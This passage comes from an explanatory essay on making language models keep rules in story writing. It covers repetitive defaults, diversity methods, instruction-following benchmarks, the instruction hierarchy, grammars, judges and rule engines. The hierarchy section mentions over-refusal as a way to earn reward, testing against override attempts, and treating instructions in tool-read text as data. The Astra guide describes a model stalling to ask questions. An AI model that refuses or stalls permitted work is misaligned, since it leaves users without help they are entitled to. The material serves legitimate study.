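The last two columns come from the public training data of OLMo 3, which Hamilton and Mimno searched for the source of the habit. The eleven words were most concentrated in post-training stories, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, just under 4%, contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the first stage of post-training to 8.0% in the preference stage and 10.9% in reinforcement learning. It was 20.4% in a source called "IF_multi_constraints", whose name suggests training in following several instructions at once. Training a model to follow rules may therefore also have taught it some of its defaults for cases the rules don't cover.

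A small share of the data can have a large effect because preference training does not simply copy frequencies. In the standard theory, it changes the probability p(y) of an answer to

p′(y) ∝ p(y) · exp( r(y) / β )

where r(y) is the answer's reward and β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. A kind of story that begins with 4% of the probability reaches 50% if its reward exceeds that of the others by about 3.2β.

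It is unclear why lighthouse stories would earn a higher reward. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content that fill many of the other stories. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to a bias among human raters towards familiar text. That could explain a general loss of variety, but it doesn't fit well with a name that hardly occurs in published novels. Retraining OLMo without the 3,053 stories would test whether they cause the habit, but Hamilton and Mimno did not do this.

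Their prompts set no rules, so the lighthouse in half the stories is a default rather than a failure to follow instructions. They mention similar behaviour with more complex prompts but give no figures. A rule setting the story in a submarine would presumably remove the lighthouse, but the model might still name the captain Elias.

### Models and people given the same premise

The experiment by Thennal D K and Hatzel is closer to the case of a thematic signature, because every prompt supplied a premise. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers, along with two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words for each prompt. Ten models then wrote two stories per prompt. As in the test of the GPT-5 judge, the task was to choose which of two stories was closer to a third, and all three came from the same prompt.

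Human annotators chose which of two stories, one by a model and one by a person, was closer to a third. When the third story was by another model, they chose the model's story in 91.1% of judgements. When it was by another person, they still chose the model's story in 72.7% of judgements, although that figure comes from only 11 comparisons.

The automatic comparisons covered 53,240 sets of three stories, testing whether a person's story or a model's was closer to the third. GPT-5 reduced each story to its theme, events and outcome, and software compared these summaries, which removed most of the effect of shared phrasing. The person's story was closer in 9.2% to 16.8% of cases when the third story was by a model, depending on the model, and in 30.8% when it was by another person.

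People's stories resemble a model's more than they resemble each other, which can happen when the model's stories lie in the middle of the human ones. Suppose each story is a point on a map, with the human stories spread evenly around a circle and the model stories packed together at its centre. Each human story is then closer to the model stories than to a randomly chosen human story two times out of three. Real stories differ in far more than two dimensions, but Thennal D K and Hatzel describe roughly this pattern for the strongest models, whose stories approximate individual human ones but lack the variety found among human stories. The small OLMo models fit the pattern less well. When the judge compared only their stories with human ones, and the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts, people's stories were as close to each other as to the models'.

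The human stories came from many authors, so comparing them with one model's output is partly comparing many writers with one. A single novelist might also return to the same plots. But stories by different models also resembled each other, so the number of authors can't explain the whole result.

### What naming a genre changes

A genre label is an easy way to change many features of a story at once. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined its effect on protagonists. Eight models wrote 4,400 stories from prompts based on 200 human stories in four genres. One of the eight, Llama-70B, then classified each protagonist on eight pairs of opposites, such as whether the character changes and whether the ending settles the character's fate.

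Some features varied by genre. Protagonists who were exaggerated types were rare in domestic stories and most common in science fiction and fantasy, where the ending settled the protagonist's fate in only 59% of stories. Other features varied little. Although thrillers often depend on concealment, almost all their protagonists behaved consistently and had thoughts and motives that were clear to the reader. Asking for a thriller therefore doesn't reliably produce a character who is hiding something.

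Each prompt paired the genre label with a premise suited to that genre, so these groups differed in more than the label. A fairer test would keep the premise and change only the label. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama.

Protagonists changed more often in the models' stories than in the human stories, and the endings more often settled the protagonists' fate. Both tendencies conflict with the debt signature, which rules out redemption and leaves the debt unresolved.

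Brei and colleagues also looked at repeated stories from the same prompt. The label for whether the ending settled the protagonist's fate was unanimous for only 3% of prompts, but this is weak evidence of how much the endings varied. The figure appears to pool all 22 stories per prompt, and the classifier disagreed with the human labels on this feature 22% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would label all 22 stories correctly less than 1% of the time, even if every ending were of the same kind.

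### Asking for something different

Thennal D K and Hatzel had models take turns writing stories from the same prompt. Each model saw all the earlier stories, including those by other models, and was told to make the next one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became somewhat less alike, but model stories remained much closer to each other than to human ones.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, did little to increase variety either. Between 0.2 and 1.0, it clearly affected only the OLMo version that had been through just the first stage of post-training. That version's rate of matching its own stories fell from 99.2% to 76.9%. The test covered only small OLMo models, but other researchers found much the same with the larger GPT-OSS 120B, where a temperature of 1.5 lowered quality and barely increased variety.

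Requests for variety can also change the wording more than the content. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) tested such requests on essay feedback and mathematics problems. For two frontier models, the requests reduced a standard measure of overlapping phrases by 33.6%. Compared with plain prompts, they enlarged the vocabulary but did not much change the mix of teaching methods.

A specific ban works better than a general request. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models and measured how often two characters drawn at random had the same name. If name i occurs cᵢ times among N characters, that chance is:

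Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [ N(N − 1) ]

The chance of a repeated name averaged 7.3% when models had no instruction about names. Telling them to avoid clichéd names did not help, and the chance rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models. Banning each model's 20 favourite names lowered it to about 1.6%, but new favourites appeared. Gemma, for example, called 44 characters Hemlock. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that such lists only displace the repetition. That is too harsh, since the bans removed more than three-quarters of it. The more serious problem was that models began inventing names. The share of English-language characters with a name found in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

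The ban nearly tripled repetition in one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model rarely named its characters by default, but it started naming them when given the list of forbidden names, using Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times.

In the most effective method, the model wrote each story with placeholders for the names, then proposed five sets of names with a probability for each. A program counted the names already used across the stories and rejected any that had become too common. This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4% and kept the proportion of real English names at 44%, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens. The results did not show that the plots became more varied.

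### Choosing with dice

In verbalized sampling, the prompt requests several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues report that it increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with a direct request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found it only about as good as simply asking for a list of answers, and sometimes worse.

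Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, compared several such methods on real users' requests for fiction. Their own method first has the model name four decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting or the narrator. For the first decision, the model lists at least 32 options, and a random number generator picks one. The process repeats for each later decision, with options that fit the choices already made. After a final random choice among eight complete plans, the model writes the story.

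They measured variety with the Vendi score. For n stories, it starts from a table of how similar each pair is, divides every entry by n, and takes the eigenvalues λᵢ of the resulting matrix:

V = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

The score is 1 if all the stories are identical and n if they have nothing in common, so it works as a count of effectively different stories. Geng and colleagues calculated it separately for eight features, including premise, setting, tone and resolution, and averaged the results. They counted only stories that scored above 95% of the average quality of directly requested ones. The table shows results for 256 stories per prompt, with a model judge's quality ratings out of 20 for all the stories:

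| Method | Claude Opus 4.8: variety | Quality | GPT-5.5: variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5.5 | 15.2 | 5.3 | 15.5 |
| Several stories in a list | 5.7 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 6.9 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| Random persona in the prompt | 8.4 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gacha decoding | 11.8 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 17.5 |

Gacha decoding roughly doubled the variety of directly requested stories and raised the quality score. It takes seven calls to the model per story instead of one, most of them to produce long lists. Using a random persona takes much less computation and increased the variety of Claude's stories by about half as much.

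The random number generator matters so much because models can list unusual options without ever choosing them. When Claude had to choose "randomly" from its own lists without the generator, the variety score for a smaller batch of stories fell from 10.1 to 6.8. On chat questions, the model's choices clustered around the middle of each list.

One prompt asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment block. With Gacha decoding, Claude wrote several stories in the second person. None of the other methods produced a second-person story in 256 attempts, although the request didn't rule it out.

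These scores partly reflect what the models were told to vary, because the prompts for Gacha decoding and the competing prompt methods named the eight features that the researchers would measure. Stories could still share names or plot turns that those features miss. But *Where You Inject Diversity Matters* (2026), a study of poems and short arguments, supports the general approach. Giving GPT-5-mini varied outlines raised a variety score for poems from 2.4 to 8.8, while verbalized sampling reached only 3.0. Quality fell from 8.3 to 8.2.

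Another option is to train a second model to write the extra instructions. In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing short texts that led another model to give varied, high-quality answers. Adding these texts to the prompts of four commercial models produced 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers without lowering quality. Training the second model adds expense, but the commercial models needed no changes.

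Researchers can also train the story-writing model directly. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) did this with two small models in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* and raised diversity scores by more than 9% on average over other approaches. They rewarded differences in genre, style, tone and named entities because stories can differ in their details and still follow the same plot.

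### Keeping the rules without determining the text

A batch of stories can follow every rule of a thematic signature and still be dull. For example, a hundred stories could all be about Elias, an archivist who owes money for a collection ruined by a leak and ends the evening watching rain on a window. Each story would follow all five rules of the debt signature. A judge who read them one at a time would pass them all, because the repetition shows only when someone compares them.

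A writer can adapt the calculation for names to measure how often stories agree on a feature the rules leave open. If a share qᵥ of the stories has the value v for that feature, the chance that two random stories agree on it is about Σᵥ qᵥ². Suppose 60 of the hundred stories take place in an archive and the other 40 are spread evenly over eight other workplaces. The chance that two stories share a workplace is 0.6² + 8 × 0.05², or 38%. With ten equally common workplaces, it would be 10%.

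The same defaults also limit how much a rule can raise a feature's frequency. A rule requiring a lighthouse could raise the share of stories with one by at most about 50 percentage points, because half already have one.

Adding a sixth rule to the signature does not make the stories more varied. If the rule sets every story in a laundry, the archives disappear but the chance that two stories share a workplace rises to 100%. If it bans archives, the model will probably turn to its next most common choice, as Gemma did with Hemlock. Variety requires rules that differ from one story to the next, and something other than the model has to choose them. Gacha decoding does this by turning features the prompt left open into different instructions for each story. Its planning prompt also tells the model not to change anything the task has already fixed, so in principle it could vary the stories without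 changing the signature.

If a model kept each rule 95% of the time independently, it would keep all five rules of the signature in 77% of stories. With four random choices added to the prompt, it would keep all nine rules in only 63%. The drop overstates the harm, since a story set in the wrong workplace still adds variety. It matters more whether the four choices make the model break the original five rules more often. Rules that are checked by a program do interfere with each other in this way, but Geng and colleagues report variety and quality, not compliance with a fixed set of plot rules. A random choice of tone or resolution seems riskier than one of workplace or narrator, because a comic tone might make a happy ending more likely.

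A writer could get some of the benefit without the extra calls by drawing up four lists of ten options, which give 10,000 combinations, then picking one option at random from each list for every story and adding the picks to the signature. Choosing the features independently reduces variety somewhat. In Geng and colleagues' test with Claude, this approach scored 8.4, compared with 10.1 for the full method.

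The model's habits will still determine whatever the lists leave out. A name is easy to control because it is a single choice that a program can recognise and count. A recurring scene, such as a clerk looking out of a window and realising something about his father, is much harder to count.

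## Systems in use: long system prompts, conflicting rules and outside checks

A commercial application's system prompt can run to thousands of words. It mixes rules about content with instructions for using software and handling exceptions. Users also make requests the developer didn't foresee.

### Real system prompts and expert-written dialogues

Qi and colleagues built AGENTIF from the system prompts of fifty AI agents, which are applications in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as web search. Forty came from public collections and ten from industrial workflows. GPT-4o drafted about twenty user requests for each agent, and human annotators rewrote them. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. These are the results for three of the best models:

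| Rules kept | o1-mini | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules stated plainly | 59.8% | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| Conditional rules | 37.5% | 35.6% | 41.4% |
| Rules shown through examples | 80.8% | 82.7% | 87.0% |
| Rules about using tools | 43.2% | 43.2% | 44.4% |
| All rules in the instruction | 26.9% | 27.2% | 22.2% |

QwQ-32B had the highest rate of keeping every rule, at 27.2%. Even o1-mini's 26.9% is surprisingly high, given that it kept individual rules only 59.8% of the time overall. If it kept each of twelve rules independently at that rate, it would keep all twelve only 0.2% of the time. But some instructions have far fewer than twelve rules, and conditional rules aren't counted when their conditions aren't met. Failures probably also cluster, since one wrong choice of tool can break several rules.

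A model given a conditional rule must also decide whether the rule applies. Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken, removed the conditions and ran the prompts again. The models then followed more than 30% of these rules, so in those cases the mistake was probably in recognising the condition. A writer who wants water damage in every scene may therefore get better results by asking for it in every scene than by asking for it "whenever the setting allows".

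The models followed rules about meaning, which covered completeness, required keywords and tone, about as often as rules about format. Qwen3-32B followed 62.5% of the rules about meaning and 57.7% of those about format, while o1-mini followed 59.1% and 66.1%. GPT-4o judged compliance with many of the rules about meaning, so lenient judging may have raised those scores.

When instructions exceeded 6,000 words, the best models almost never followed every rule. Longer prompts also contain more rules, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Qi and colleagues recommend splitting a task that needs such long instructions into smaller tasks with shorter instructions.

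He, Li and colleagues (2025) report much higher scores in *AdvancedIF*. Experts wrote 1,645 dialogues and a list of up to 20 criteria for each. The model o3-mini judged each final answer, which passed only if it met every criterion.

| Kind of dialogue | Number | Average criteria | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed request | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
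| Instructions carried over several turns | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| Instructions in the system prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |

GPT-5's headline score of 77.9% gives the three kinds equal weight. Weighted by the number of dialogues, it is 76.7%.

The system-prompt dialogues have the lowest scores, but they also have the most criteria. If criteria failed independently, GPT-5 would need to meet each one about 96.8% of the time to reach its 72.8% score on these dialogues. The same calculation gives 95.1% for instructions carried over several turns and 98.1% for single requests. By this estimate, GPT-5 finds it harder to follow instructions carried over several turns than to follow a system prompt.

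More reasoning helped with single requests but hardly at all with system prompts. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's score on single requests fell from 86.9% to 81.3%, while its system-prompt score stayed at about 73%. Claude 4 Sonnet showed a similar pattern.

### Why the two scores are so far apart

The number of rules explains little of the gap between 27% and 78%. If a model follows each rule 96.8% of the time, going from 9.8 rules to 11.9 would lower its chance of following them all only from 73% to 68%. The age of the models doesn't explain the gap either, since GPT-4.1 is about as old as the newest models in AGENTIF and averaged 62.9% on *AdvancedIF*.

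The content of the prompts probably matters more. *AdvancedIF* avoids ambiguous requests, and the person who wrote each prompt also wrote its criteria. AGENTIF's system prompts come from people trying to make a product work. GPT-4o extracted their rules, and annotators checked them. About a quarter of the instructions contain rules about other rules, such as which of several to follow. Models did worst when such a rule told them to follow only one particular rule.

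Differences in scoring may widen the gap. AGENTIF checks many rules with code, whereas *AdvancedIF* relies entirely on a model judge, and Harada and colleagues found that such judges can be far too lenient. *AdvancedIF* also kept only dialogues in which a model had failed to follow instructions, which would narrow the gap because it makes the benchmark harder than ordinary use.

Neither score estimates how often a current model would keep the debt signature. Five plain rules about a story are much easier to find and understand than a dozen scattered over four pages of software instructions. But most rules in both tests can be checked against a particular feature of the answer, while whether a story follows a rule against redemption depends on the whole plot.

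### Models released in 2026

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports *AdvancedIF* scores of 85% for Microsoft's model and 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the shares of individual rules followed, whereas GPT-5's 77.9% is the share of answers that follow every rule, so the scores don't show that either model beats GPT-5. With the benchmark's average of 7.6 rules per answer, a per-rule rate of 86% would mean that about 32% of answers follow every rule if failures were independent, or 86% if each failing answer broke every rule.

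The report also shows how much a model's ranking can depend on the kind of rule tested. On IFBench, which uses 58 types of precise rule that code can check, Microsoft's model scored 69% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 50%. But the two nearly tied on *AdvancedIF*, and people who compared their answers to 1,276 everyday tasks saw no clear difference in how well the models followed instructions. A writer choosing a model for fiction therefore can't rely on scores for rules that code can check.

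Newer models are also improving faster in capability than in consistency. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives agents each task three times. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the share of general tasks solved at least once rose from 80.8% to 91.3%, but the share solved all three times rose only from 70.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.3% at least once and 62.9% all three times. Most of these failures don't involve breaking a rule, since only 15.6% fall in the category that includes ignoring a constraint, using the wrong format or solving a different task. Developers should still run a prompt several times before trusting it, because one good answer may be luck.

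### The order of authority

When two instructions conflict, a model needs some basis for choosing between them. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) traces the usual solution to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues, which ranked system messages above user messages and put messages from tools below both. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes four levels:

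system > developer > user > tool

System-level rules include OpenAI's safety policies, and developers write the instructions for their own applications. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one. In OpenAI's example, a developer tells a maths tutor model not to give away answers, and a student asks for just the answer to an equation. The model should help the student factor the equation instead.

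Training a model to respect this order is hard. The model may understand the order but fail because the rule is too complicated. The right way to resolve a conflict can also be a matter of opinion, so a model used as a judge may reward the wrong answer. And a model can earn high rewards by refusing too many requests. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 mini on simple conflicts where code can score the responses. In one, a higher-ranking message says to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a lower-ranking message is written to get a different answer.

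OpenAI then tested the model on other conflicts. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Conflict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Training on simple rules evidently carried over to other conflicts with users, but it did not help with conflicts between the system and the developer. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, and the model's science and mathematics scores held steady. But its win rate against an older model in ordinary chat fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and another preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The training may have made its answers somewhat less appealing.

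A success rate of 95% still allows many failures in a long conversation. If conflicts were independent, a model with that rate would resolve ten in a row correctly 60% of the time. At 83%, it would do so only 16% of the time. These figures are for one small model, and Balp-Straffon and colleagues found large differences between models.

Developers also test models against deliberate attempts to override rules, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted more than 99.7% of them. That figure doesn't measure how well the model handles a user who just wants a different story.

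Suppose a developer puts the debt signature in the system prompt of a story-writing application, and a user asks for the clerk to win the lottery and repay everyone. Under the order of authority, the developer's instruction clearly takes priority. If the user instead asks for "a hopeful ending", the two instructions may not conflict. The clerk could make a friend and still owe the money, which would satisfy both people, but the model might treat the request for hope as a reason to redeem him. OpenAI's training avoids such cases because code can't score them.

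The order of priority doesn't help when both instructions come from the same level. A writer who types the signature into a chat and later asks for a happy ending has given two user instructions. The writer may have changed the plan or forgotten the rule. It is safer to name the rule and say whether the new request replaces it or has to fit within it.

### Trained habits and text the model is reading

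An instruction can also conflict with a habit the model learned in training. OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-6 Astra says the model is more likely to ask the user a question when the answer could materially change the result. It may therefore stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. The guide suggests prompts to counter this habit, but it calls them a starting point and tells developers to test them on their own tasks. It gives no measured success rate, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. It does show that OpenAI, which trained the model, doesn't assume a single line in the prompt will reverse a trained habit.

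In principle, an explicit rule should override a default, but giving the rule priority doesn't remove the default's influence. A rule against redemption in stories still has to counteract a tendency like the one that led GPT-4o to add a hint of recovery to its story about a grieving parent.

Prompts can also reinforce a trained tendency. OpenAI added safety rules for particular subjects to the system prompt and tested its newly trained model on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. The model refused or safely redirected more of the disallowed requests than the original model did, and OpenAI reports no drop in helpfulness. These rules govern content and had a measurable effect, but safety training had already encouraged what they required. A rule that runs against training could have a much smaller effect.

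Material that the model reads can also conflict with the writer's rules. Suppose a writer supplies an old outline that contains the note "End with the clerk paying his creditor." If the outline arrives through a tool such as a file reader, OpenAI's order of priority puts it below the writer's rules, and the model should treat the note as information rather than an instruction. If the writer pastes the outline into the chat, the model has to work out that the note is part of the material. Labelling the outline as an abandoned draft makes this easier.

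Narrative text also influences what the model writes next, but it contains no instructions, so no order of authority applies to it. If an earlier chapter introduces the clerk's rich uncle, the writer has to revise the chapter or add a specific rule about the uncle's money.

### Restricting the output to a grammar

Sometimes a developer needs more certainty than a prompt can give. One option is to restrict the output to a formal grammar, a precise description of which strings are allowed. At each step, software works out the set Aₜ of tokens that could still lead to a valid output. It gives all other tokens a probability of zero and rescales the rest:

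p′(yₜ) = p(yₜ) / Σ p(v), for yₜ in Aₜ, with the sum over all v in Aₜ

This makes an invalid token impossible, not just unlikely. The output can still fail if it reaches its length limit before it is complete. Developers mainly use the method for data that another program has to read. For example, a story planner could have fields for the debtor, the creditor and the debt's status, with "unpaid" as the only allowed status.

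A grammar can also ban an exact word, require a fixed last sentence or set the number of paragraphs. It works on strings, so it can't detect that "the slate was clean" means the debt is gone. A plan whose status field is "unpaid" doesn't guarantee that the debt stays unpaid in the story the model writes from it.

Blocking tokens one at a time can also lead to poor text. Suppose a model begins a story with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the continuations after A satisfy the grammar, compared with all of those after B. Without restrictions, 0.9% of the model's stories would be valid and begin with A, and 10% would be valid and begin with B, so A would open only about 8% of the valid stories. But both openings are allowed at the first step, so the restricted model still chooses A 90% of the time. The grammar then forces it into continuations to which it assigns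 very low probability, and these may read badly.

### Checking and rejecting

The alternative is to let the model finish, check the whole text and reject it if it breaks a rule. In the example with two openings, this keeps the natural proportions of valid stories, but only 10.9% of attempts are valid, so getting one takes about nine attempts on average. For rules that code can check, such as a word limit, the accepted text will comply if the code is correct. The program may need a limit on attempts, because a model that fails once on a prompt tends to fail again.

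For a rule about plot, the program has to rely on a model judge. Suppose 78% of a model's stories contain no redemption. The judge passes all of these and also 40% of the others. The share of accepted stories that really keep the rule is then:

0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22 × 0.40) ≈ 90%

Retrying a story until the judge accepts it raises compliance from 78% to 90%. More attempts can't raise it further, because rule violations that the judge misses remain in the accepted stories.

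Vague rules are especially difficult for a judge. When Liao and colleagues compared verdicts on rules judged one at a time with verdicts on a full list of 57, many of the large changes involved rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm". Judges also became more lenient about some of OpenAI's highest-ranking rules, including one about staying within an agreed scope. The overall findings held when the list stated OpenAI's order of priority. So telling a judge that the redemption rule matters most does not reliably replace defining redemption or checking that rule separately.

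### Moving decisions out of the model

A developer can also take some decisions away from the model. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways to combine a language model with a rule engine, a program that draws conclusions from explicit rules. The model reads and writes ordinary language, while the engine decides what counts as a fact and what happens next. The engine treats the model's answers as data and stores each one with its date, the prompt and the model that produced it, so that someone can trace a decision later.

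Several of the catalogue's designs, which concern documents, conversations and transactions, could be adapted to fiction. In "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the model suggests an action and the engine accepts it, narrows it or refuses it with a reason. For the debt story, a program could record that the clerk owes £4,000. Before each scene, the model would propose events from a fixed list, and the program would refuse any that repaid or forgave the debt. The debt would reliably stay in the program's record, but the model could still write a scene that contradicts that record.

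To catch such a contradiction, a model has to read the finished scene and report any change to the debt. Handschuh and colleagues call this "Model as Sensor". In their system, the model can support each reported fact with a quotation, and code checks that the quotation appears in the source. The engine accepts a fact based on this evidence, not on the model's stated confidence.

Quotations help more with rules that require something in a story than with rules that forbid something. If the debt must still stand at the end, the model can quote a sentence from the last page as evidence, and code can confirm that the sentence is there. This catches invented evidence but not a misreading. If the story must not contain a redemption, no quotation can prove that it doesn't. The program could require a quotation whenever the model reports a redemption, which would expose some false alarms, but if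 the model overlooks a redemption, there is no quotation to check.

"Fail-Safe Union" addresses missed violations by taking the strictest of several verdicts and treating a missing verdict as a reason for caution. If three judges each miss 40% of redemptions independently, only 6.4% get past all three. If each judge also wrongly rejects 5% of good stories, together they reject about 14%. Judges based on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

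Handschuh and colleagues also treat a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an "unclear" verdict and a fact the engine can't establish as separate results. This helps with ambiguous endings. If a clerk confesses and then changes nothing, a program that allows "unclear" can send the story to an editor instead of forcing a yes or no.

In "Model Selects, Rules Write", the program inserts some passages word for word. A writer could supply the last sentence, "The debt was still £4,000 when he locked the office," and have the program add it to every story. The sentence's wording would always be correct, but it might contradict the paragraph before it.

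| Method | What it can enforce | What can still go wrong in the debt story |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting output to a grammar | Layout, fixed values, exact words | A paraphrase says that the debt is gone |
| Checking with code and rejecting | Anything code can measure, such as length | The story has the right words but the wrong events |
| Checking with a judge and rejecting | Nothing with certainty, though it can reduce violations | The judge misses a redemption |
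| Keeping decisions in a program | The program's own record and its choice of events | The prose contradicts the record |
| Inserting fixed text | The exact wording of a passage | The rest of the story conflicts with it |

These designs take time to build, and Handschuh and colleagues report cases in which a model alone did as well as or better than the combined system. A rule engine makes more sense for a game or a long serial than for one short story, because the same debt has to persist through hundreds of scenes in the longer work.

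None of the methods can enforce a theme. Code can confirm that the word "debt" appears and that a record is marked "unpaid", but a story could meet both conditions and treat the debt as a passing joke. Only a reader or a model judge can assess whether the debt shapes the clerk's choices, because that depends on what the events mean. A writer can check a single story by reading it. An application that produces thousands can use code to check the literal rules and have people read the unclear cases.
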